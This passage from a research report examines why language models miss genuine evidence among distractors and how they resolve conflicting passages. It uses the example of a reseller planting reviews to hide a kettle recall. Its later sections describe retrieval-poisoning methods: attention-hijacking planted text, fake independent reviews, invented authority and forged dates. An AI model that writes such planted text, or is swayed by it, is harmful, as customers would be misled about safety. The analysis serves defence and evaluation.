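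These estimates warrant caution. Gao and colleagues selected the heads because they attend strongly to genuine passages, so other heads probably have smaller margins. They also averaged the scores within each passage. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so averaging underestimates the attention a passage receives when a few of its tokens score very high, and a planted passage might have such tokens.

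Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed dilution more directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to read a whole collection of documents in its context and name the one that answers a question. On questions from MS MARCO, it named the right document first 95.8% of the time with 500 documents in the context and 0.2% of the time with 10,000, or about a million tokens. In one of its layers, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the overall size of that output barely changed because other documents made up the difference.

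Individual heads still gave the right document their highest score more often than the model named it. This fits the table above, where the genuine passage keeps the top score but loses most of the attention. When Gollapudi and colleagues scaled up the attention scores according to the number of documents and let fewer documents take part in attention in the middle layers, the model's success rate with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20%. This is better evidence for dilution than the measurements alone because it shows that changing the attention mechanism improved the results.

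However, the experiment can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more similar text. Each question had 24 hard distractors in the full collection. The 500-document version contained the right documents for all 400 questions plus 100 others picked at random, so a typical question had none of its own hard distractors in that version. Dilution may matter in other systems too. *LongGuard* (2026) names it as the leading candidate explanation for why guardrails (models that label text safe or unsafe) miss unsafe text in long inputs.

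### The highest of many random scores

The discussion so far has treated the margins as given. Ghaffari and colleagues ask what happens when distractors' scores vary at random and the number of distractors grows. The highest score among 1,000 distractors will usually exceed the highest among 100, even if the average is the same in both groups. If the genuine passage's score has an upper limit, some distractor will eventually reach that limit as more are added.

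Their theorem concerns one decisive item, whose attention score is never higher than $\gamma$, and $N$ distractors, whose scores come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model needs to give the decisive item a share of at least $\rho$. When the share is lower, the chance of a correct answer is at most $a_0$, the base accuracy, which the model might reach by guessing or from what it learned in training. Accuracy with $N$ distractors then satisfies

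$$A_N \le a_0+(1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N,\qquad b=\gamma+\tau\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

This $b$ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The softmax temperature $\tau$ divides every score before softmax and equals 1 in the formulas above.

The proof depends on a single distractor. The quantity $b$ is the score at which one distractor alone pushes the decisive item's share of attention down to $\rho$. If $\rho$ is one half, the logarithm is zero and $b$ equals $\gamma$. A distractor that scores at least as high as the decisive item takes at least as much attention, which leaves the item with no more than half. Other distractors can only reduce that share further.

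All $N$ distractors must therefore score below $b$ for the decisive item to keep a share above $\rho$. Each does so with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, and because the scores are independent, they all do with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$. The model may always answer correctly when this happens, but otherwise it does so at most a fraction $a_0$ of the time. Adding the contributions from these two cases gives the bound.

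Suppose the base accuracy is zero and the threshold $b$ is three standard deviations above the mean, so that a single distractor exceeds it only about once in 740 cases. The table gives the resulting limit on accuracy and the threshold at which that limit would reach 90%.

| Distractors | Limit on accuracy, threshold at 3σ | Threshold needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.3σ |
| 100 | 0.87 | 3.1σ |
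| 1,000 | 0.26 | 3.7σ |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 4.3σ |

The last column grows roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ because of the shape of the normal distribution. The probability that a score exceeds $x$ falls off approximately as $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$, so we expect about $N e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ distractors to score above $x$. That number drops to about one when $x=\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is roughly where the highest score lies. The genuine passage's score, measured from the distractors' average, has to rise at the same rate to stay ahead.

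The theorem covers only failures caused by one high-scoring distractor, not the combined weight of all the others, so the slow growth of the square root of a logarithm understates how hard it is for a model to keep up. With $\sigma$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, the exponentials of 10,000 random scores add up to about 16,500. The genuine passage would need a score of 9.7 to get half the attention, more than twice the 4.3 in the table.

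Holding a fixed share of attention is therefore the stricter requirement. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) puts the necessary margin at the order of $\log N$. Bansal and colleagues prove that a margin of at least

$$\log\frac{(T-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

over every other token guarantees a share of $1-\varepsilon$ in a context of $T$ tokens. To guarantee half the attention, the margin must be 4.6 against 100 competitors and 9.2 against 10,000.

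No model can increase its margins forever. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay between fixed limits, every item's share must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. Such limits apply to models with a finite vocabulary. How soon this matters depends on the margin. At the margins that Gao and colleagues measured, halving the share of a genuine passage would take between 1,100 and 22,000 easy passages of the same length, but only 7 to 20 hard ones.

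Reasoning step by step before answering doesn't automatically solve the problem. Each reasoning token also draws on the context through attention, and Bansal and colleagues prove that a token can carry no more of the genuine passage's signal than the share of attention it gives that passage. In their tests with small Qwen3 models, extra reasoning helped in short contexts and did little in long ones. Reasoning could still help if one step happened to produce a query that matched the genuine passage much better. To improve that match, Bansal and colleagues took each new context and briefly retrained the part of the model that computes queries on it. This raised the average results of a 4-billion-parameter model by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-context benchmarks.

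### How realistic the assumptions are

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumption that scores are independent and normally distributed on two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. They hid one sentence containing a code among 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences and recorded how much attention each sentence received. They used the standardised logarithms of these attention values as a stand-in for the raw scores.

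The distributions were not normal. In Gemma, extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution, and more so as sentences were added. With 100 sentences, the scores in both models were also clearly not independent. A sentence's position alone affected how much attention it received.

The average highest score was nevertheless often close to the predicted $\sqrt{2\log N}$. In Llama it was 93% to 97% of the prediction. In Gemma it was close with 20 sentences (2.31 against a predicted 2.45) and with 100 (3.02 against 3.04), but far higher than predicted with 50 (4.18 against 2.80). The theorem seems to give the rough size of the highest score, but not reliably enough to predict a particular model's accuracy. The highest score can also grow faster if high scores are more common than the normal distribution implies. If the distribution's upper tail falls off exponentially, the highest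 score grows like $\log N$ instead of $\sqrt{\log N}$.

Correlated attention scores can either help or hinder competing text. Ten near-copies of the same review will have similar scores, so they offer fewer separate chances of an unusually high score than ten unrelated reviews would. But if one copy scores highly, the other nine probably will too, and their weights add up.

The assumption that only one item is decisive fits the shop, which has one recall notice. If an operator has several documents with the same warning, their shares of attention add up. In the example with ten hard distractors, a second genuine passage with a score of 9 would raise the combined genuine share from 0.21 to 0.35. A question that depends on several different facts is harder, because the model has to find each of them.

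The fixed threshold is the least realistic part, because a model has hundreds of heads that may attend to different passages, and information can reach the answer through any of them. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) does report something like a threshold in one small model, whose performance hardly suffered until the attention mass on the evidence fell to about 0.35. Liu describes this result as predictive, not causal.

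Ghaffari and colleagues define $N$ as the number of distractors with a realistic chance of scoring close to the genuine passage, which can be far smaller than the number of passages in the context. A thousand reviews of an unrelated product, such as a toaster, might add almost nothing to $N$. In their behavioural tests, similar wording did far more damage than extra filler, which supports this definition.

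### When an attacker chooses the competing text

The theorem describes text that nobody has selected to do harm. Ghaffari and colleagues do not prove what changes when an attacker selects the text; that is an inference from the formulas.

In the theorem, a large $N$ is dangerous because each random distractor is another chance of a high score. An attacker can instead plant one passage that scores above $b$, which lowers the limit on accuracy to $a_0$ even if that passage is the only competitor in the context. A margin that grows like $\sqrt{\log N}$ offers no protection against this, because the attacker's score doesn't depend on $N$.

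The larger margin, of order $\log N$, is enough even when every competitor scores as high as the margin permits, so it covers some deliberate attacks. But it assumes that the genuine passage scores well above everything else, and an attacker would try to make that false. If nine planted reviews had the same score as the recall notice, the notice would receive a tenth of the attention. If they each scored one point higher, it would receive about 4%.

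Recall notices are public, so a reseller trying to reach such scores can write a review that uses the same product name, month and phrases about the handle. Gao and colleagues' hard distractors only matched a question by keyword, yet they came within 2 to 3 points of the genuine passage. A passage written specifically to compete with the genuine one could probably come closer.

A review that copied the recall notice word for word would score about as well as the notice, but it would also reveal the recall to the customer. The reseller needs text with a different message that still matches the features the model's attention heads respond to. Those features may differ from head to head, and the reseller can't see the attention scores of a hosted model. The reseller could develop the text on an open model and hope it also works on the hosted one, or use trial and error on the shop's website.

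The convex curve also favours a small attack. If the context contains no hard distractors yet, the first planted review does more damage than any later one. If a popular product has many genuine comments about its handle, the curve may be flat before the reseller posts anything, and another review with an ordinary score would do little further damage.

### Planted text that draws attention

*Eyes-on-Me* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that attackers can write text to attract a model's attention. The attack splits a planted document into a reusable part and a neighbouring region, which holds whatever content the attacker wants the model to use. The reusable part is optimised to direct attention to that region. It works on a small set of attention heads whose behaviour the researchers had found to correlate strongly with successful attacks. Because the reusable part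 doesn't depend on the content, an attacker can prepare it once and apply it to new targets with almost no extra work.

The researchers tried the attack in 18 combinations of dataset, retriever and answering model. On average it succeeded 57.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for earlier methods. A single optimised part also worked on retrievers and models that the attacker had no access to while preparing it, which weakens the objection that attention scores are hidden. The success rates cover the whole path from search to answer, so some of the increase of 36 percentage points may come from better retrieval rather than from attention.

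Planted passages can also attract attention without being designed to. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five retrieved documents per question and, in the attacked cases, replaced two of them with documents made by the PoisonedRAG method. For each document, they summed the attention it received from the answer's tokens and divided the total by the document's length. Attention was spread fairly evenly over the five documents when there was no attack, but concentrated on the two planted documents when there was one. Part of the difference could come from removing two ordinary documents that might have held useful information.

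*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) reports the same side effect for existing attacks in general and argues that it is hard to avoid, since a few passages that control an answer must influence the model more than ordinary passages do. The study uses attention only as a proxy for influence and does not claim that attention causes the answer. The direction of causation is uncertain because a model that has begun to write the planted answer will naturally attend to the passage containing it.

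Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that attacks succeed by hijacking attention, but one of their own results complicates this. A detector they trained on attention patterns could still recognise attacks that failed to produce the intended answer, although it did better on attacks that succeeded. In the failed attacks, the planted documents had evidently affected the model's attention without determining its answer.

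Gao and colleagues also found that a more favourable distribution of attention doesn't always improve accuracy. Lowering the softmax temperature to 0.9 increases every margin by about 11%, which should help the genuine passage, but it made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less accurate at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the model had learned to work with a temperature of 1, so changing it disrupted other computations.

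## What experiments show about length, distractors and contradictions

If added text does harm just by making the context longer, the reseller can bury the recall notice under any text, and the shop should keep its contexts short. If added text does harm only by competing with the notice, a hundred toaster reviews are harmless, but a few reviews of the Alder 2 may do a lot of harm. The attention formula allows both effects, and researchers who have tried to separate them disagree about which one matters.

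### Position in the context

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that language models were better at using information at the start or end of a long input than information in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) presents a proof that this pattern exists before a model is trained. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, which favours the start of the text, and each layer passes on its input alongside its output, which favours the end. Standard training apparently doesn't remove the pattern.

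Recent large models show little position bias in their answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models 20 documents per question and moved the one containing the answer between five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, a two-point gap is about ten answers, so part of it may be chance. DeepSeek-V4's gap was wider in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are nearly immune to position bias.

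Position still affects small models. Ghaffari and colleagues reran the 2023 test on Gemma-3-4B with 40 questions. The model got 52.5% right when the genuine passage came first and 32.5% to 40% when it came later. In a RAG system, though, planted passages can land in bad positions too. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that position made only a marginal difference in practical RAG because it affected distracting passages as well. The shop would lose nothing by putting its own notices first, but this probably wouldn't help much with a large model.

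### Losses when the filler is invisible

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that longer input by itself harms performance. They took short problems and inserted filler between the necessary information at the start of the input and the question at the end. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programs and sums of three variables from a list of 50.

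The first filler was a collection of essays. With about 30,000 tokens in the input, Llama-3.1-8B could evidently still find the text, since it recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them had fallen by 24.2%.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, and accuracy still fell. They then hid the filler completely, using a mask that prevents the model from attending to it. The model now read exactly the same words as in the short version, but its position numbers jumped by up to 30,000 between the information and the question. Accuracy changed as follows:

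| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| School mathematics | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
| Multiple choice | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| Short programs | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

Both models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues could test larger commercial models only with blank space, and these mostly lost less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and 1 on multiple choice, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on mathematics. Claude lost 68 points on multiple choice, far more than the rest, but its results need caution because the published table has identical figures for two different tasks.

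In one remedy, the model copied out the relevant information and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics from 36% to 67%. It would help less against the reseller, because the model may copy out the planted reviews along with everything else relevant to the kettle's safety.

### Neutral text and rival statements

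Yinuo Liu reaches the opposite conclusion about looking up facts. In these tests, one sentence gives a secret code for a common noun, such as the river, and the model has to complete a sentence with that code. The surrounding text is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of statements in the same format that each give a code for one of 51 nouns. The length and the position of the genuine sentence stay the same, so only the content of the surrounding text differs.

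Liu tested five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, it was between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other four models also stayed accurate with neutral filler at up to 4,000 tokens, but the accuracy of the fourth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

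Since there were only 51 nouns, some of the competing statements gave a different code for the river itself. These contradictions caused nearly all the loss of accuracy, while statements about other nouns had little effect, even though they had the same format. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without contradictions and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, a single contradiction typically cut the probability of the correct code to a quarter of its value without filler. Two cut it to about a tenth, and six or more to about 3%.

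Contradictions became more common as the context grew, and every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one. Liu acknowledges that the experiment therefore doesn't show what effect thousands of similar but compatible statements would have.

### What hiding the filler measures

Liu also repeated the masking experiment. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens, which reproduces Du and colleagues' finding. But in the code task with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 to 0.99 when the filler was visible and 0.48 to 0.54 when it was hidden.

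Hidden text can't be more distracting than the same text in plain view, so the mask must do harm in some other way. Liu attributes this harm to long gaps the mask creates in the position numbers, gaps of a kind that models never encounter in training. If so, the losses in the table above reflect these gaps as well as any effect of length.

Blank space is an unusual input too. Although it is supposedly the least distracting filler, it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy the most on multiple-choice questions at 4,096 tokens. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the same text hidden and 36.0% with blank space.

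This objection weakens two of the three experiments by Du and colleagues, but not the one that used essays, because essays are ordinary visible prose. Liu has no comparable test on multiple-choice questions beyond 4,000 tokens and accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

### When the context doesn't settle the answer

If a context gives two codes for the river in otherwise identical sentences, a reader can't work out which code is correct. The researcher knows which sentence is genuine, but nothing in the text distinguishes it, so even a model that attended perfectly to both would have to guess.

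A similar test by Ghaffari and colleagues makes this easy to check. They gave Gemma-3-4B a genuine sentence containing a code, along with 50 distractor sentences, and varied how many of the distractors were decoys that matched the genuine sentence in everything but the code. The last column of the table below, calculated for this report as a comparison, shows the score a reader would get by picking one of the candidate codes at random.

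| Decoys | Accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Each row is based on 15 trials, so one answer changes the accuracy by 0.07. The two columns agree about as closely as such small samples allow. Ghaffari and colleagues correctly interpret the steep initial fall as a sign that a few confusable decoys cause most of the loss in accuracy. But guessing alone would produce the same curve, so the result is weak evidence that the model overlooked the genuine sentence.

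Guessing between two codes may not explain all of the losses Liu reports. A model that split its probability evenly between them would keep half the original probability on the correct one, while Qwen2.5-1.5B typically kept only a quarter. However, a model that put nearly all its probability on one code and was right half the time would also score badly on this measure.

Small models did well when distractors resembled the genuine sentence without contradicting it. Gemma-3-4B answered every question correctly when the distractors contained codes in the same format under a different label, such as a backup code. It also made no mistakes with up to 400 sentences (about 5,400 tokens) of unrelated filler.

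The reseller would already succeed by making the assistant guess. But the evidence is less evenly balanced in the shop's context than in these tests, because a recall notice has a source and a date, which a model may use to choose between conflicting claims.

### Very long contexts

Compatible distractors can still do serious harm when there are enough of them. Gao and colleagues tested this with 128,000-token contexts and questions from four standard datasets. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove any hard distractor that contained the answer, so a correct reading of the context always led to the right result.

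As the attention curve suggests, the first hard distractors did the most harm. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with easy filler, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 58% of the total loss. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-Next-80B, so it isn't confined to the smallest models. At this length, though, a tenth of the distractors is about 100 passages, so the result doesn't mean that one or two passages on the right subject would ruin an answer.

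Gao and colleagues then tested how much accuracy filtering could recover. They began with 131,000 tokens, 80% from hard passages and 20% from random Wikipedia passages, and removed hard passages in steps. In a second series, they began with 20% hard text and removed only random passages. Until the context had shrunk to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by almost the same amount whichever kind of passage they removed.

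In the second series, the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens throughout. Removing text that competed only weakly still improved the answers, which is difficult to explain if competition from hard distractors is all that matters.

Another experiment shortened the context while keeping the proportion of hard text at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy improved as the context got shorter. Shortening the context also removed hard passages, so this improvement alone doesn't isolate the effect of length. But the accuracy curves for the three proportions largely overlapped, even though the 80% version had four times as much hard text as the 20% version at any given length.

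Filtering out hard passages had a distinct advantage only at the last step, which cut the context from 47,000 to 27,000 tokens and the share of hard passages from 44% to 3%. Gao and colleagues call this an idealised case that a realistic retrieval system would struggle to reach. A filter that removes most of the misleading passages from a very long context may therefore help mainly by making the context shorter.

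### Larger and newer models

Ghaffari and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 100 questions that each required two supporting paragraphs, and added other paragraphs to bring the context to lengths between 4,000 and 512,000 tokens. The extra text had no measurable effect up to 32,000 tokens, where the model answered 65% of questions correctly, compared with 66% at 4,000. Accuracy then fell to 59% at 128,000 tokens and 57% at 512,000.

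In another test, the model received only the 16 paragraphs that best matched the question's keywords. At the longest setting, this selection included both supporting paragraphs for 79 of the 100 questions. On those 79, accuracy was 71% with the selection and 60% with all the paragraphs. Keyword matching tends to keep hard distractors and discard unrelated text, so this result also suggests that the amount of text itself does some harm in very long contexts. For the other 21 questions, the selection left out at least one supporting paragraph, and the overall gain was only 2 points. Selecting 192 paragraphs raised the gain to 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 14.

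Their other tests of commercial models were smaller. GPT-4o had to retrieve a fact from a passage of a novel that also contained several decoys. The surrounding story made clear which value was correct. GPT-4o succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences and in 8 out of 10 with 300, 500 or 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys.

A third test used 300 records about fictional characters, totalling about 20,000 tokens. When every record had the same format but concerned a different character, GPT-4.1 answered 58 of 60 questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 32 of 36. Neither model made mistakes when the records were unrelated. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, and the successful ones may have been easier than average. Records about characters with the same surname caused fewer errors than records that shared only the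 format, so distractors with similar names aren't necessarily the most confusing.

Newer models appear in Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*. One of the tests, BABILong, scatters simple facts about people, objects and rooms through prose from books, with up to 32,000 tokens of text. Arjmandi cut each input to a quarter of its length in two ways, first by removing only irrelevant prose and then by cutting out the middle regardless of its content. The scores, from 0 to 1, were:

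| Model | Full text | Only irrelevant prose removed | Middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

Removing the irrelevant prose helped the two weaker models but made no significant difference to the two stronger ones. The averages probably understate the effect, because a quarter of the inputs contained no irrelevant prose to remove. Some researchers measure the effect of length by cutting out the middle of a text, but the last column shows that this destroyed the necessary facts in more than 99% of cases in this test.

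Arjmandi's second test used lists of connections between points in a network, where the irrelevant entries have the same format as the relevant ones. Removing the irrelevant entries made no statistically reliable difference to any of the four models' scores. In a third test, which asks for one particular reply from a long conversation containing repeated requests, removing the other turns lowered Sonnet's score by 0.11. Stronger models evidently tolerate a good deal of irrelevant text, but these tests did not include text written to mislead them.

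### Whether lost attention causes the errors

Liu compared attention with errors in the most detail, using 126,473 trials. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the attention mass on the genuine sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while context length explained 2% to 8%. Both figures use logarithms. Adding the number of contradictions explained almost no further variation.

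We would expect this if contradictions did harm by drawing attention away from the genuine sentence. But the direction of causation is as uncertain as it is for planted documents, and Liu didn't alter the attention to see whether the answers changed. In contexts without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, although there was little loss to explain. The failed temperature experiment by Gao and colleagues also gives reason for doubt, since sharper attention made the answers worse.

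*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding irrelevant sentences, which neither answer the question nor suggest a rival answer. In its example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting a short remark about computers in front lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which would cut the word's odds to a third if other scores stayed the same. A longer remark lowered the score by 2.3, almost as much as the 2.6 drop caused by a false statement that the capital is Munich.

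Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the effect to a small group of attention heads. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads moved some of their attention from the question to that sentence. They began to promote words connected with computers, and they promoted "Berlin" less because they drew less from the question.

The researchers then prevented about ten such heads, or 1% of the total, from attending to the context when the model produced its answer. Across four mathematics and question-answering tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors and largely preserved the benefit of helpful context. Changing the attention changed the answers, so attention in at least these heads contributes to the loss.

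Blocking twice as many heads recovered only about 31%, because some of the additional heads also read useful information. Attention to the irrelevant text is also not the only way that text affects the answer. In another experiment, Kukreja and colleagues blocked a large group of heads in the middle layers from attending to it, and the score for the correct answer hardly recovered. Replacing the same heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text restored 41% to 90% of the lost score, because the disturbance had already spread to other parts of the computation. Their main tests used four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they make no claim about text from an attacker.

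### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the experiments use different tasks. To look up a code, a model has to find one sentence and copy a number, and small models can do this through thousands of tokens of neutral text. To solve a mathematics problem, a model has to work through several steps after finding the information, and irrelevant text can interfere with any of them. A lower score for the right answer also doesn't always cause an error. The remark about computers makes "Berlin" less likely, but "Berlin" may still be the model's first choice.

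Length also matters, but mostly at sizes that Liu didn't test. GPT-4.1 got worse somewhere between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the filtering experiments by Gao and colleagues started at 131,000. We can't infer a common threshold, because the models and questions differ, and performance on harder tasks fell at much shorter lengths in the essay experiment. Still, for the shop's assistant, which reads ten passages and up to 8,000 tokens, a contradictory review is probably a greater risk than a long one. The monthly summariser reads 150,000 tokens or more, so even unrelated reviews might make its summaries worse, although Gao and colleagues tested question answering and leave summaries to future work.

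Nearly all the distractors in these experiments came from keyword searches, novels, random lists or fixed templates, so an attacker's text could probably cause larger losses. The artificial contradictions also gave the model a second code but no reason to prefer it, whereas the reseller can give one by writing that the maker has inspected the March kettles and withdrawn the recall.

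## How models choose between conflicting passages

The recall notice and a planted review claiming that the maker has withdrawn the recall cannot both be right. This is a knowledge conflict between two passages in the model's context. A knowledge conflict can also arise between a passage and what the model learned in training.

A planted passage can cause both kinds of conflict at once. A text that names Munich as the capital of Germany contradicts the model's training and any genuine passage on the subject. But the kettle recall happened after the model's training, so the model can compare the review only with the notice.

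The customer may never learn that the passages disagree. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on texts containing two contradictory answers to the same question. When the texts were about 1,000 words long, almost all replies gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt discouraged such a mention by asking for a name and nothing else, but models still did not mention most conflicts in the settings without that request.

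### Track records and dates

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured how strongly different cues influence 13 models. They constructed 500 fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree about a simple fact, such as where an object is, and changed one cue at a time. To test the effect of a source's track record, they stated that seven of one source's eight earlier reports had proved correct but only four of the other's eight, and then swapped the records. The effect of the swap is

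$$\Delta = \Pr(B \mid LH) - \Pr(B \mid HL)$$

Pr(B) is the share of replies that choose claim B. In condition LH, the source of claim B has the better record, and in HL the source of claim A does. An effect of 100 percentage points means the model always chose the claim whose source had the better record, and zero means swapping the records made no overall difference. The researchers measured the effects of time and order in the same way. In separate requests, they asked each model which source had the better record.

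The table shows results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of better record | Effect of later event | Effect of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 87 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 25 | −2 |
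| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 68 | −14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 52 | −44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 44 | −8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 76% | 0 | 17 | 39 |

Seven of the eight models almost always identified the better source when asked, but the effect of the record on their choices ranged from 0 to 100 points. A test that only asks a model which source is more reliable would not detect this variation. The scenarios have no correct answer, so the figures measure how much a cue affects a model's choices, not its accuracy.

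All eight models favoured the claim about the later event, some heavily. This is often sensible, because situations change and an inspection in May could supersede a recall in March. But the reseller can put any date in a review, and the model usually can't check it.

Models also make mistakes when the dates are genuine. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 960 questions with conflicting statements from different times. The best model, GPT-5, answered 68% correctly.

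### Apparent authority

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models favour some kinds of source over others. They used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read two tables that gave different values for one fact about an invented person, building or product, and then chose between the two values. The researchers first showed the tables without sources (context C) and then attributed each table to an invented source (context C′). The influence of the sources is the change in the probability of answer A:

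$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Every model favoured a table with a source over one without. Government agencies had the most influence overall, followed by newspapers, then individual people and social media users. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. An academic title had only a weak effect.

In these tests, the source was a name in a table's heading, and the models couldn't check it. A review that quotes an invented statement by a safety regulator might benefit from the same tendency, although Schuster and colleagues didn't test sources quoted inside other sources.

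### Repetition and majorities

Repetition could overturn this ranking. Schuster and colleagues compared three ways of strengthening the side of social media users in conflicts with a government agency. The shifts are averages over the 13 models.

| Change to the users' side | Shift towards the users |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 34 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 points |
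| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |

All 13 models favoured the users over the agency when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same person. When two users shared one table, the models still favoured the agency. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second source.

Telling models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect further by training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with and without repeated text, and adding a prompt about credibility. When a government agency conflicted with an unattributed claim, the effect of repetition fell from 46 points to 10. The model's preference for the agency when nothing was repeated also fell, from 30 points to 22.

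Newer commercial models seem harder to sway with plain copies of a report. Zhang, Jiang and Lu first repeated a report, then attributed the copy to another speaker, and finally based it on a separate observation. These steps shifted GPT-5.4's choice by 3, 1 and 75 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 17, 10 and 27 points. With GPT-6 Sol, repetition apparently counted against the claim by 23 points, while a separate observation added 42.

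Giving weight to separate observations is reasonable, but a reseller can invent them. Five reviews under different names, each with its own story about a March kettle that passed an inspection, would look like independent evidence. The scenarios specified which reports shared an origin, which a shop's assistant would not normally know.

### Relevance and confident wording

In an older study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used real web pages instead of invented facts. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they showed models one paragraph arguing for each answer and asked them to decide using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the answer the paragraph supports. The Llama 2 set contained 238 questions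 and 2,208 paragraphs.

Relevance to the question mattered far more than style. Adding an opening line stating which question the page addressed substantially raised the page's win rate, although the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or more confident wording either made no difference or lowered it. The models in this study, which included GPT-4 and the first Claude Instant, are now several generations old, so these findings may not hold for current models.

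Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate single paragraphs for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, but the ratings had little correlation with the win rates. Schuster and colleagues found closer agreement when they asked models which of two sources was more credible, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the model named one source and favoured the other in its answers. An operator therefore has to test a model with conflicting passages to find out which it follows.

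### Order

The order of the passages affects some models strongly and others hardly at all. Among the eight models in the table, Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last claim by 44 points, and InternVL3.5-14B favoured the first by 39. Order made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol and Kimi-K2.6.

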